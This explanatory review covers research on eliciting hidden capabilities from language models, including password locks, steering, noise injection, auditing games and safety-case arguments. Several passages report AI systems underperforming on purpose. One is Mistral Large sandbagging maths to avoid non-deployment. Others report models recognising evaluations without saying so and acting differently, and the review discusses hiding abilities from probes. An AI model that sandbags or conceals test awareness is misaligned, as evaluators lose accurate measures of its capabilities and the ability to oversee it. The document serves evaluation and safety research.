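Researchers test elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden a capability themselves. They know roughly what score a successful method should reach, so they can measure how close each method comes. With an ordinary model, the limit is unknown. If fine-tuning raises the model's score from 40% to 60%, its limit might be 60% or 95%, so the tester can't tell how well the method worked. Models trained to have a known property for such tests are called model organisms.

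### Password locks

The usual model organism for elicitation is a password-locked model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes how to build one by fine-tuning a strong model on good answers to prompts that contain the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that don't. After training, the model writes good code with the password and bad code without it. The password contains no information about the task, so it can't be the source of the ability.

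The share of the gap that a method recovers is

share = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

where the elicited score is what the method achieves without the password. Suppose a model scores 30% without the password and 80% with it. A method that gets 70% has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80% of the gap. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 10 points, an error of 3 points in the elicited score changes the share by 30 percentage points.

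The share can also exceed 100%, because the password score comes from one setup and may not be the best the model can do. In the example, a method that reached 85% would have recovered 110% of the gap. The share therefore measures how well a method undoes the lock, but not how much of the model's capability it draws out.

The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but the results were encouraging. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on one kind of problem often restored ability on other kinds, sometimes even when those had different passwords.

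Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, were less useful. After training on them, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored well below what it achieved with the password. Without any good demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did badly in maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

### The Elicitation Game

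*The Elicitation Game* compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, a new kind that is harder to unlock. To make a circuit-broken model, researchers first add a password lock and then train the model's internal activations as well as its answers. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), this second stage pushes the activations in the middle layers away from their earlier values whenever the password is missing.

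On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help. A tester who relied on prompting for code because it had worked on multiple-choice questions would have missed the circuit-broken model's hidden ability, so testers need to check a method on the type of task where they plan to use it.

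The failure of steering turned out to depend on how the researchers steered. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried again with eleven password-locked models that answered school science questions. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount of some direction to the activations. Le and colleagues instead set the activations to a chosen position along that direction:

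h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 along which the locked and unlocked states differ, and t is the chosen position along v. In a small Qwen model, the position was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until t reached about 30, then rose steeply. Setting t to zero therefore left most of the ability hidden, even though v was the right direction.

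The table gives the average share of the gap recovered for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Gap (points) | Steering, t from unlocked state | Steering, t = 0 | Fine-tuning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98% | 34% | 102% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 99% | 90% | 103% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96% | 68% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98% | 25% | 90% | 0% |

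Le and colleagues also ran their method on the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*. It recovered 99% of the gap for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 94% for the base version of Mistral and 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

These figures overstate how well steering works without the password, because the researchers read t from the model's activations with the password in the prompt. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. When Le and colleagues found t without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but no password, so it still looks like the better choice for an unfamiliar model.

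Results were much worse on circuit-broken models. On the ones that Le and colleagues built themselves, steering recovered −11% of the gap, which means it lowered the score slightly. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%. Yet with the password, accuracy was within four points of the original model's, so the ability was still there. Someone without the password who saw several quite different methods fail might reasonably have decided that the model couldn't do the task.

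*The Elicitation Game* had elicited the hidden ability from its own circuit-broken models, so success seems to depend on how the ability was hidden or elicited. It also depends on the scoring rule. On a circuit-broken model released with the earlier study, steering appeared to recover 89% of the gap when a program compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and steering recovered 35% of the gap if only coherent answers counted.

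### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can also change the weights at random. This requires only a test with marked answers, not a password or demonstrations. Random changes should mostly harm an ordinary model, but in a model that underperforms on purpose, they may disrupt the underperformance before they do much damage to the ability.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to models in 100 small steps, with five random draws at each step. They divided each model's best score from any noisy version by its original score. For ordinary models, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. Some increase is expected by chance because the best score is picked from about 500 results. The ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models prompted to answer badly, and was 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models.

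The ratio can be high even when noise recovers only a small part of the gap. If noise raises a model's score from 4% to 20%, and the model scores 80% with the password, the ratio is 5 but noise has recovered only 21% of the gap.

Nobody had locked Mistral Large or told it to do badly, but while looking through files in the test environment, it found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It then scored 66.6% on 30 school maths problems, while two noisy versions of it scored 100%. Luck is unlikely to explain the perfect scores, because if each problem had an independent two-thirds chance of success, the chance of even one perfect score in 500 tries would be about 1 in 400. However, this result comes from one model in one artificial situation.

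Later results for trained locks have been disappointing. Noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models were hiding ability and 1.04 where they weren't. That difference is statistically significant but too small to be much use for judging any one model. With models that were prompted rather than trained to do badly, they typically saw a ratio of about 2.

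Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, suggests why noise works in some cases and not in others. A model that underperforms on a cue must detect the cue and connect it to a worse answer. Mahran assumes that increasing noise first destroys whatever the weights and input encode most weakly. If it destroys the cue or the connection before the ability, the score rises to whatever the noisy model can still achieve; otherwise the score doesn't rise. Noise should therefore reveal less on tasks that take many layers of processing.

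Mahran ran no experiments, and the explanation depends heavily on the assumption about what breaks first. It is also hard to reconcile with Le and colleagues' result. Their questions were easy and multiple-choice, so Mahran's explanation would require the locks to have been encoded unusually strongly. One of Mahran's predictions would be simple to check on a password-locked model. If noise removes the lock, the noisy model should give the same answer to each question with and without the password, not just get a similar overall score.

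### A blind test

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, withheld that information from the team testing the models. One team prepared five models, two of which had password locks. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and on which tasks.

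The second team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. These counts come from five models and one team, so they give only a rough idea of how well evaluators would do in general.

Training was much better at removing the locks than at detecting them. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a task raised both locked models above their password scores on the tasks where they had been underperforming, although the researchers learned this about one of them only after the game. But ordinary models sometimes improved too. One gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On tic-tac-toe, the demonstration taught most models to score nearly 100%, because the opponent always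 played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

One of the locked models showed the same problem on a set of hacking tasks. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. By the formula above, fine-tuning recovered about 270% of the gap. The lock can't account for the other 22 points, so a tester who attributed the whole rise to sandbagging would have badly overestimated it.

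Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the task to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting to detect it. This suits a tester who mainly wants the highest score and doesn't need to know why the earlier one was low. Fine-tuning requires good demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

### From planted locks to ordinary models

Planted locks are probably easier to undo than real under-elicitation. Researchers usually add them in a short round of fine-tuning at the end of training, which further fine-tuning may reverse. In the 2024 study, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers had also trained most of the larger models specifically to do the task well when the password was present, which may make the good behaviour easier to elicit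 than it would be in an ordinary model.

If a lock is trivial to undo, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues, success against it is evidence that the lock is weak and only slight evidence that the method is good. Strengthening the lock takes extra training, which may destroy the hidden ability. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that the password still unlocks the ability, or they may blame an elicitation method for failing to find an ability the model no longer has.

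But deliberately hidden capabilities can also be harder to elicit than those an ordinary model fails to show. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was enough to reveal text-davinci-002's arithmetic, whereas fine-tuning barely changed the performance of Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models. In the blind test, one team was trying to mislead the other, and there is no reason to expect that with an ordinary developer's model. So if a method recovers 95% of a deliberately hidden capability, no standard adjustment to that figure can estimate the share it would recover on an ordinary model.

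Whether a steering direction works seems to depend more on the cause of the low score than on the subject of the test. Le and colleagues found that a direction from school science questions also worked on hazardous biology if the model had the same kind of lock, but directions did not transfer reliably between kinds of lock. Directions taken from models prompted to answer badly recovered about 0% of the gap in password-locked versions of the same models, compared with 96% to 104% when the direction came from a model with the same kind of lock. If success doesn't transfer between two artificial causes of underperformance, there is little reason to assume that it transfers to natural causes nobody has identified.

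Even if a method recovers everything a planted lock hides, the model may be capable of more. Suppose a model scores 30% without its password, 80% with it, and 90% in a better scaffold that nobody has tried. A method that reaches 80% without the password has recovered all the hidden capability but still falls ten points short of what the model could score. The 2024 study makes a similar point: its locks test whether a method can find abilities that some prompt would reveal, not what tools or further training might add.

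When a method is tested on a model whose capability was deliberately hidden, failure is more informative than success. Adding noise recovered almost nothing from eleven models known to have the capability, so a tester who adds noise to a new model and sees no improvement has learned very little. Success on capabilities hidden in many different ways justifies some trust in a method, but how much depends on how closely any of those test cases resembles the model being evaluated.

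### When the model suspects a test

Researchers can add or remove a password, which is a fixed piece of text, but an ordinary model may respond to anything in its situation, including signs that it is being tested. In AISI tests described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

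A model that recognises a test might underperform, try harder, or behave as it would have anyway. The drop in Mistral Large's score shows that a model can underperform without being told to, but Mistral Large was responding to an explicit incentive, and suspicion of being tested might have had no effect by itself.

Some evidence suggests that newer models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a tester can't correct a score for the effect.

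Researchers can measure the effect by comparing a model's scores on the same tasks with and without signs of a test. Le and colleagues did this with a model they had trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without the suggestion and 4% with it, even when the suggestion used wording new to the model. Steering then recovered 99% of the gap, but only because the researchers could record the model's activations when it had no reason to suspect a test. Such recordings would be hard to get for a model that recognises most of its tests.

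## How far the pharmacological analogy holds for AI systems

To draw dose–response curves for AI models, testers first have to decide what corresponds to the drug, the dose and the tissue. There are two reasonable ways to assign these roles.

| Pharmacology | Model as the drug | Prompt or steering vector as the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Effort spent on elicitation, such as tokens or hours | Steering strength, or number of examples in the prompt |
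| Tissue | The benchmark and scaffold | The model, in a particular setting |
| Efficacy (plateau) | The best score the model reaches with any amount of effort | The largest change the vector or prompt can produce in that model |
| Potency (EC50) | The effort that gets half of that score | The strength that gets half of that change |

The first mapping treats capability as the plateau. It has some support from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed team. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, and the researchers fitted each model's average score after t hours with

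S(t) = Smax / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Multiplying the top and bottom by t^β turns this into the Hill equation, with hours as the dose, Smax as the plateau, t_mid as the EC50 and β as the Hill coefficient. The fit was very close for all five models, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. The curve describes only averages, and scores on a single task often stay flat for hours and then jump.

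The second mapping treats the AI model as the tissue and the prompt as the drug. The model's capability then corresponds to Em, the most the tissue could do with any drug, rather than to the plateau of the curve. In the operational model of drug action, the plateau is Em · τ/(1 + τ), which falls short of Em by Em/(1 + τ). A mediocre prompt is a partial agonist that levels off below Em. With an Em of 80 and a τ of 3, for example, the prompt levels off at 60, 20 points below the model's capability. This mapping is closer to what testers do, since they hold the model fixed and vary the prompt, but it makes capability, the quantity they want, the hardest one to measure.

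### Steering the same model in chat and as an agent

The most direct test of the analogy uses the second mapping. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the effect of steering vectors that make a model refuse requests more or less often, both in a chat setting, where the model answered a single message, and in an agent setting, where it received the same request inside a ReAct scaffold with dummy tools. Pinto tested six open models, two of them in both directions, which gave eight pairs of curves with about 200 requests at each steering strength.

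Researchers often summarise such a comparison by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat at one steering strength. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it weakens steering. Pinto calculated the ratio at many strengths and also fitted an EC50 in each setting. Six of the eight pairs of curves passed a validity check.

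| Model and aim of the steering | EC50, chat | EC50, agent | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | Not calculated |

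In all five cases with a ratio, the agent setting seems to amplify steering at some strengths and weaken it at others. A difference in EC50 can explain part of this. If two curves have the same plateau and a Hill coefficient of 1, with an EC50 of 10 in chat and 5 as an agent, the agent effect is 1.8 times the chat effect at a strength of 1, but only 1.05 times at 100, where both curves are close to the plateau. A difference in EC50 alone would bring the ratio towards 1 without crossing it, so the curves must also differ in something else, such as their steepness or starting level.

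The ratio can also hide opposite changes. As an agent, Llama needed 21% more steering to reach half of its maximum response, while Qwen2.5-7B (more refusal) needed 37% less to reach half of its own. Yet the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a strength of 53, which on their own would suggest that steering had carried over almost unchanged in both models.

The fitted plateaus in the two settings agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinto does not conclude from this that the settings differ in potency but not in efficacy, because when steering reduces refusals, both curves end close to zero wherever they began. If refusals fall from 80% to zero in chat and from 50% to zero when the model acts as an agent, the plateaus match even though the effects are 80 and 50 percentage points. For OLMo, the fitted plateaus were identical, but a separate estimate of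 how much effect the steering could produce differed by 0.178 between the settings.

Shifting the chat curve sideways fitted the data better than rescaling it vertically in all five cases, or in four of the five without the highest strengths. But in three cases the size of the shift depended on where along the curve Pinto measured it, so the agent curve is not simply the chat curve moved sideways, and the change in EC50 measures the shift at only one height. Llama's estimated shift was 1.25 units near the bottom of the curve and 0.78 near the top.

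One of the two excluded pairs shows how a curve-fitting program can go wrong. Steering OLMo-2-7B towards refusal raised its response as an agent to 0.995 at a strength of 30. At 43, the response dropped to about zero because nearly all the output was incoherent. The program fitted a falling curve to these points and put the EC50 at 37, which implied that the agent setting needed 20 more units of strength than chat. In fact, the measured responses first passed the halfway point at a strength about 3.6 units lower in the agent setting than in chat. Pinto left the case out, although it would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

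Without it, only Llama provides evidence that an EC50 can rise. Under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths, the confidence interval for Llama's shift just includes zero. The evidence that the agent setting changes the EC50 is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it can raise the EC50 is weak. The result about the ratio doesn't depend on Llama, because the ratio also crosses 1 in the other four cases.

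Pinto also tried to predict the shift from measurements taken before the model generates any text. The preregistered forecast was that Gemma's EC50 would be higher when it acted as an agent, but it was 38% lower. For now, finding the right strength in a new setting requires measuring the curve there.

These experiments concern how readily a model refuses, which isn't a capability. Steering has had mixed results with capabilities, as it failed to reveal hidden knowledge in *The Elicitation Game*, but Le and colleagues later made it work on some of the same models. So Pinto's study supports the analogy as a way to measure steering, but whether the analogy also works for elicitation depends on four assumptions.

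### A single dose with a common unit

A milligram of a drug is the same amount in every patient, but the meaning of a given steering strength changes from model to model because their internal activations differ in size. The chat EC50s in the table differ by a factor of 479. When Pinto divided each one by the typical size of that model's activations, the factor fell to about 22, which is still far too large for a common scale. Ratios of strengths within one model are safer to compare across models. Gemma's shift was −886 units and Qwen2.5-7B's was −12, but both models needed about 62% of the chat strength.

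A drug must also survive digestion and travel through the blood before it reaches its target. A steering vector goes straight into the chosen layer, so the dose received roughly equals the dose given. But in one of Pinto's checks, the same nominal strength displaced Llama's activations 19% further in the agent setting than in chat. A vector that reaches its target also isn't necessarily selective, because every later computation that reads from the layer receives it too. Ablation, which switches off part of a network, has the same problem because it removes everything that part does.

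Tokens and hours are better units, although the same amount can have different effects depending on how the model uses it. On 17 of the EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 with one 12-hour run and 36.1 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. But on medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs beat one long one. Doctors deal with this by prescribing a schedule as well as a daily dose, and testers can likewise report how they divided the budget.

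Prompts have no obvious unit. The best candidate comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who put examples and steering on one scale. They asked models whether they would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They varied both the steering strength, m, and the number of examples in the prompt, N, up to 128. The log-odds of an answer that matched the personality followed

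log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B.

The formula gives the number of examples that steering can replace. If a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering, 16 with one unit of steering and 4 with two. The first unit replaces 20 examples and the second only 12. In pharmacological terms, steering makes the examples more potent.

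This works because every example has the same form and supports the same behaviour. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can't be measured as a number of examples. The steering strength that matches a prompt also depends on the subject. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared steering with prompts meant to put a simulated person in a certain frame of mind. The lowest steering strength had less effect than the prompt when the theme was gratitude, and more when it was lack of control.

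*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measures prompts in a unit defined as one rule for replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 such rules at once and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. But this unit measures how much work a prompt gives the model, and adding rules makes performance worse. There is still no unit for how well a prompt elicits an ability.

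### A curve that keeps rising

The Hill equation assumes that a larger dose never reduces the effect. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) report that whether steering meets this condition depends on what the tester measures. They analysed a simplified language model mathematically, then tested the predictions on eleven real models, steering towards concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics.

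With stronger steering, the probability that the output expressed the target concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, as the Hill equation would suggest. The probabilities of most individual words related to the concept rose and then fell, because a few words eventually crowded out the rest. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. At small steering strengths, this decline grew with the square of the strength in either steering direction.

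At very large steering strengths, the output stopped depending on the prompt. Models rescale their activations before choosing a word, so a huge steering vector outweighs everything else. With strong steering towards mathematics, the most likely next words included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". A measure of subject matter could rate such output as highly mathematical, but a model can't solve a problem if its output doesn't depend on the question. A plateau in how strongly a concept appears is therefore little evidence about capability.

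Pharmacologists handle a similar problem with the therapeutic window, the range of doses large enough to work and small enough to avoid serious side effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes steering similarly. As the strength increases, the behaviour changes, then reaches a "sweet spot", and finally collapses. As a side effect, Qwen2.5 models steered towards an emotion began to insert Chinese words. In the experiments with simulated people, the share of answers that a program could read fell to 72% and 77% at the highest strength.

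Performance can also fall as other kinds of dose increase. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting than at the one below. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied a setting that controls how strongly preference training acts on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model did well on the study's logic test only at values between roughly 0.008 and 0.012, and even there the result could change with the random seed. A tester who tried a few widely spaced values would probably have missed that range.

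EdgeBench records the best score an agent has reached so far, so its curves can't fall even if the agent's work gets worse over the last six hours. The token curves that McFadyen and colleagues drew can't fall either.

### A plateau that belongs to the model

Some plateaus come from the benchmark, for example when its answer key contains mistakes. Others come from the scaffold, as in the poetry experiment, where agents did better after a fresh start.

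*EdgeBench* gives a case where one setting, the size of the context window, probably affects both how fast a model improves and the plateau it approaches. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If the longer window only made the model faster, both versions would approach the same plateau. On a curve shaped like Opus's average over all the tasks, the 5.8-point lead would then shrink to about 1.7 points after twelve hours. If the longer window only multiplied the plateau, the lead would grow to about 7.6 points. The observed lead of 4.4 points is between these two values.

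A plateau is also hard to estimate before the curve reaches it. EdgeBench compared the Hill form with other S-shaped formulas, including the log-Gompertz and Weibull curves, and found that all fitted almost equally well. The table shows the result of making each formula pass exactly through a model's published averages at 2, 4 and 8 hours.

| Formula | Opus 4.8: plateau | Opus 4.8: time to half | GLM-5.1: plateau | GLM-5.1: time to half |
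|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 54 | 0.8 hours | 66 | 6 hours |
| Log-Gompertz | 55 | 0.9 hours | 99 | 77 hours |
| Weibull | 52 | 0.6 hours | 51 | 1.9 hours |

All six curves come within half a point of the model's score at 12 hours. For Opus, which had nearly levelled off, they also roughly agree on the plateau. For GLM-5.1, which scored 37.4 at 12 hours and was still improving, their plateaus range from 51 to 99. Two of the three formulas put its plateau above that of Opus, although Opus scored higher at every time tested. Fitting the complete data would give steadier estimates than fitting three rounded averages, but it would still require guessing what happens after the last measurement. *EdgeBench* says that Smax isn't necessarily an absolute upper limit.

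GLM's potency is just as uncertain, because its EC50 is the time to reach half of an unknown maximum.

In some experiments the dose-response curve is nearly straight over the whole range tested. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models towards moral values such as fairness, and summarised each response with a single slope. In the one model whose full curves it shows, the responses were close to straight lines. The slope at the bottom of a Hill curve with n = 1 is Emax divided by EC50, so a slope of 4 could come from a plateau of 40 and an EC50 of 10, or from a plateau of 400 and an EC50 of 100. Reporting only the slope is the right choice here, since the data can't separate efficacy from potency.

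### A dose that leaves the system unchanged

An experimenter can wash a drug out of a tissue and check that the tissue still responds as it did before. The equivalent check is easy for prompts, tokens and steering vectors, because starting a new conversation without them restores exactly the same model.

Within a long run, though, the system does change. The model's weights stay fixed, but an EdgeBench agent accumulates notes, files and feedback from a hidden judge, and its advantage over repeated fresh starts comes from keeping them. Part of the plateau in the first mapping may therefore reflect information the agent gained during the run, as well as what the model could already do.

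Fine-tuning breaks the assumption outright because it writes information into the weights, but it can still produce a dose–response curve. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that the share of the performance gap recovered grows logistically with the number of trained parameters. Researchers can also measure the dose in bits, using the excess description length from *Bits That Count*.

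The plateau is hard to interpret because some of it may reflect new ability. Donoway and colleagues treat the size of the dose as evidence of whether the drug revealed an ability or added one. Pharmacologists don't need such a measure because they can assume a muscle could already contract before the drug was given.

### Different causes of the same plateau

Even a perfect curve from a system that meets all four assumptions would not separate the model's capability from the scaffold's contribution, a problem pharmacologists also face with the operational model. If a model's score levels off at 50% as its token budget grows, it may be a strong model in a poor scaffold or a weaker one in a good scaffold. Using more tokens in the same scaffold can't show which is true.

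Pharmacologists can settle the question by disabling some of the receptors. The equivalent for a language model would be a treatment that weakens a prompt's influence without changing the model's ability. Adding noise to the weights doesn't qualify, because it damages both. It isn't clear what would qualify, since nobody has identified anything in a language model that behaves like a pool of interchangeable receptors.

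The comparison with a full agonist holds better. If a stronger method raises the same model's score to 90%, the first scaffold elicited at most five-ninths of what the model can do, since an even stronger method may exist, as with drugs. But unlike a drug, fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the ability that the 90% reflects.

*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves a related result about training. It defines a model's response as the average change in its measured capabilities after a brief round of training, divided by the strength of that training. Suppose two models have identical scores, but one gains 10 points per unit of training and the other gains 2. Any formula that uses only their scores must make the same prediction for both. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 6, which is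 off by 4 for each model. In general, the error for at least one of the models is at least half the difference between their responses. The proposed remedy is to give each model a small, controlled amount of training and measure its response, which is the same idea as testing a second dose.

### The metric as an assay

Pilocarpine looked like a partial or a full agonist depending on which step of the cell's signalling chain the researchers measured. The choice of metric can have the same effect with a language model.

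Suppose Model A solves each task in a benchmark on 10% of attempts and Model B on 30%, with every attempt independent. With one attempt per task, B scores three times as high, which looks like a difference in efficacy. With 50 attempts and a perfect checker, A scores 99.5% and B almost 100%. Their plateaus are now practically the same, and the models seem to differ only in potency, since A needs 22 attempts to pass 90% and B needs 7. Many attempts can turn a low success rate into a near-perfect score, much as a large receptor reserve lets a weak drug produce a full response.

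Anyone who says that models have equal efficacy therefore needs to name the metric, just as a pharmacologist names the tissue and the response.

### Where the analogy gives a rule

For steering, the analogy gives testers a procedure they can follow now. They should measure the curve in the setting where they will use the model, because an EC50 from chat may be wrong for an agent. Pinto fits curves only when the data for both settings include at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and fall on both sides of the EC50. Only one of 25 pairs of curves in an earlier study's data met these criteria. At each strength, testers should also measure output quality and try random vectors of the same size, which help show whether the chosen direction matters or whether any vector of that size would have the same effect.

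For tokens and hours, testers should report how much a model needs to reach a fixed score, because half of an unknown plateau is a poor reference point. On EdgeBench, GPT-5.5 reached a score of 37 in a little over two hours, and GLM-5.1 took ten to twelve. That comparison requires no fitted formula and won't change if somebody later runs both models for a week. Testers should report a plateau only if the curve has flattened within the tested range, and they should then also report the scaffold, the context window and how they divided the budget.

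For prompts and scaffolds, the analogy suggests only that testing one setup is as uninformative as testing one dose. Setups don't lie on a common scale as doses do, so trying ten prompts is like testing ten different drugs at one dose each. A tester therefore can't use the analogy to choose which setup to try next, or to decide when to stop, since there is no plateau to look for.

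## What a measured elicitation gap allows one to claim

Testers have no plateau to look for, so they stop when they run out of time, money or ideas. If the model still fails at a dangerous task, that failure alone doesn't justify saying that it can't do the task, as testers would like to, or releasing it on that basis, as its developer would like to.

Suppose a company has decided not to release any model that can score 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and the best setup its testers found scores 30%. The case for release then runs as follows:

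1. No relevant user could find a better setup today.
2. A model that could carry out the real attacks would score at least 50% on the test.
3. The model was not holding back.
4. Methods that people discover later will add less than 20 points.
5. Therefore the model can't carry out the attacks, and won't be able to while the 20-point margin lasts.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The measured elicitation gap plays a smaller part in the argument than one might expect, because the argument depends on setups that nobody tried. If the testers' first prompt scored 18%, the gap of 12 points they measured at that prompt covers only the setups they did try. A large measured gap is a warning that elicitation matters on this test. A small one may mean that little is left to find, or only that the testers kept trying similar setups.

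Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind safety claims of this kind. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when elicitation gives an upper limit on what a model will do after release. Both separate misuse by people from harm a model might cause by acting on its own, and the assumptions are much easier to defend for misuse.

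### Matching the people who might misuse the model

For misuse, the testers have to be at least as good at elicitation as the people they are worried about. Redwood Research suggests comparing the two groups' labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled, so if the team fails, the terrorists probably would too. Testers can also have better access. A company can let them fine-tune the model and give them a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface.

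Testers compare less well with stronger users. Barnett and Thiergart think it could be hard to anticipate everything a well-funded state might try. A company also cannot hire a team that outmatches everyone who downloads a model's weights. Redwood Research replies that testers can read the same published techniques as a lone attacker, so they should stay competitive with that attacker. This works only if testers keep repeating their tests and the company can still restrict the model when the results change.

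Effort is also an imperfect predictor of who will find the right setup, since a prompt as effective as "Let's think step by step" takes almost no work to try. When thousands of users experiment independently, one of them may find a setup that 100 professionals missed, and the others can copy it.

### Whether the test stands in for the real task

Failure on a test is good evidence that a model is incapable of a harmful task only if the task requires the ability that the test measures. A model that can't find flaws in software might still get into a company's network in a way the testers didn't expect, such as by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Testers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it.

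AI agents may approach a task in ways that people wouldn't. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, according to Redwood Research. Testers who design a task around how people would do it can therefore underestimate a model that works differently.

Easier tests make the inference safer, because a model that fails at a simple part of an attack is unlikely to manage the whole. But strong models soon pass easy tests, and then the company can no longer cite failure as evidence that they can't carry out the whole attack, even though passing doesn't show that they can.

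### Ruling out underperformance

A model can perform below its capability without sandbagging. It may avoid harmful subjects out of habit, or imitate how a person would do a task when it could do better another way. Redwood Research considers two remedies.

The method that needs fewer resources is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. If that training includes some dangerous tasks, it should remove habits that show up across many tasks, such as a general reluctance to cause harm. But this method could easily miss a model that underperforms on only a few strategically important tests.

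The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself, using some tasks for training and keeping the rest for the test. Suppose the testers randomly split ten dangerous tasks in half. If the model underperforms on just one of them, say colluding with another AI, there is a 50% chance that the task ends up in the test half and the model is never trained on it. If the model underperforms on three, the chance that all three end up in the test half is only about 8%.

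If a model hides many of its abilities, training is likely to stop it from doing so. Training may not stop a model that hides only one, but its score on that ability may be suspiciously low. Redwood Research thinks this could make sandbagging difficult, except on abilities whose normal level nobody can predict, such as fooling a probe that reads the model's activations.

Training also has to reward the model for doing its best. If human demonstrators are worse at the task than the model could be, imitating them teaches the model a worse method. Human graders may fail to recognise good work, although they can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes.

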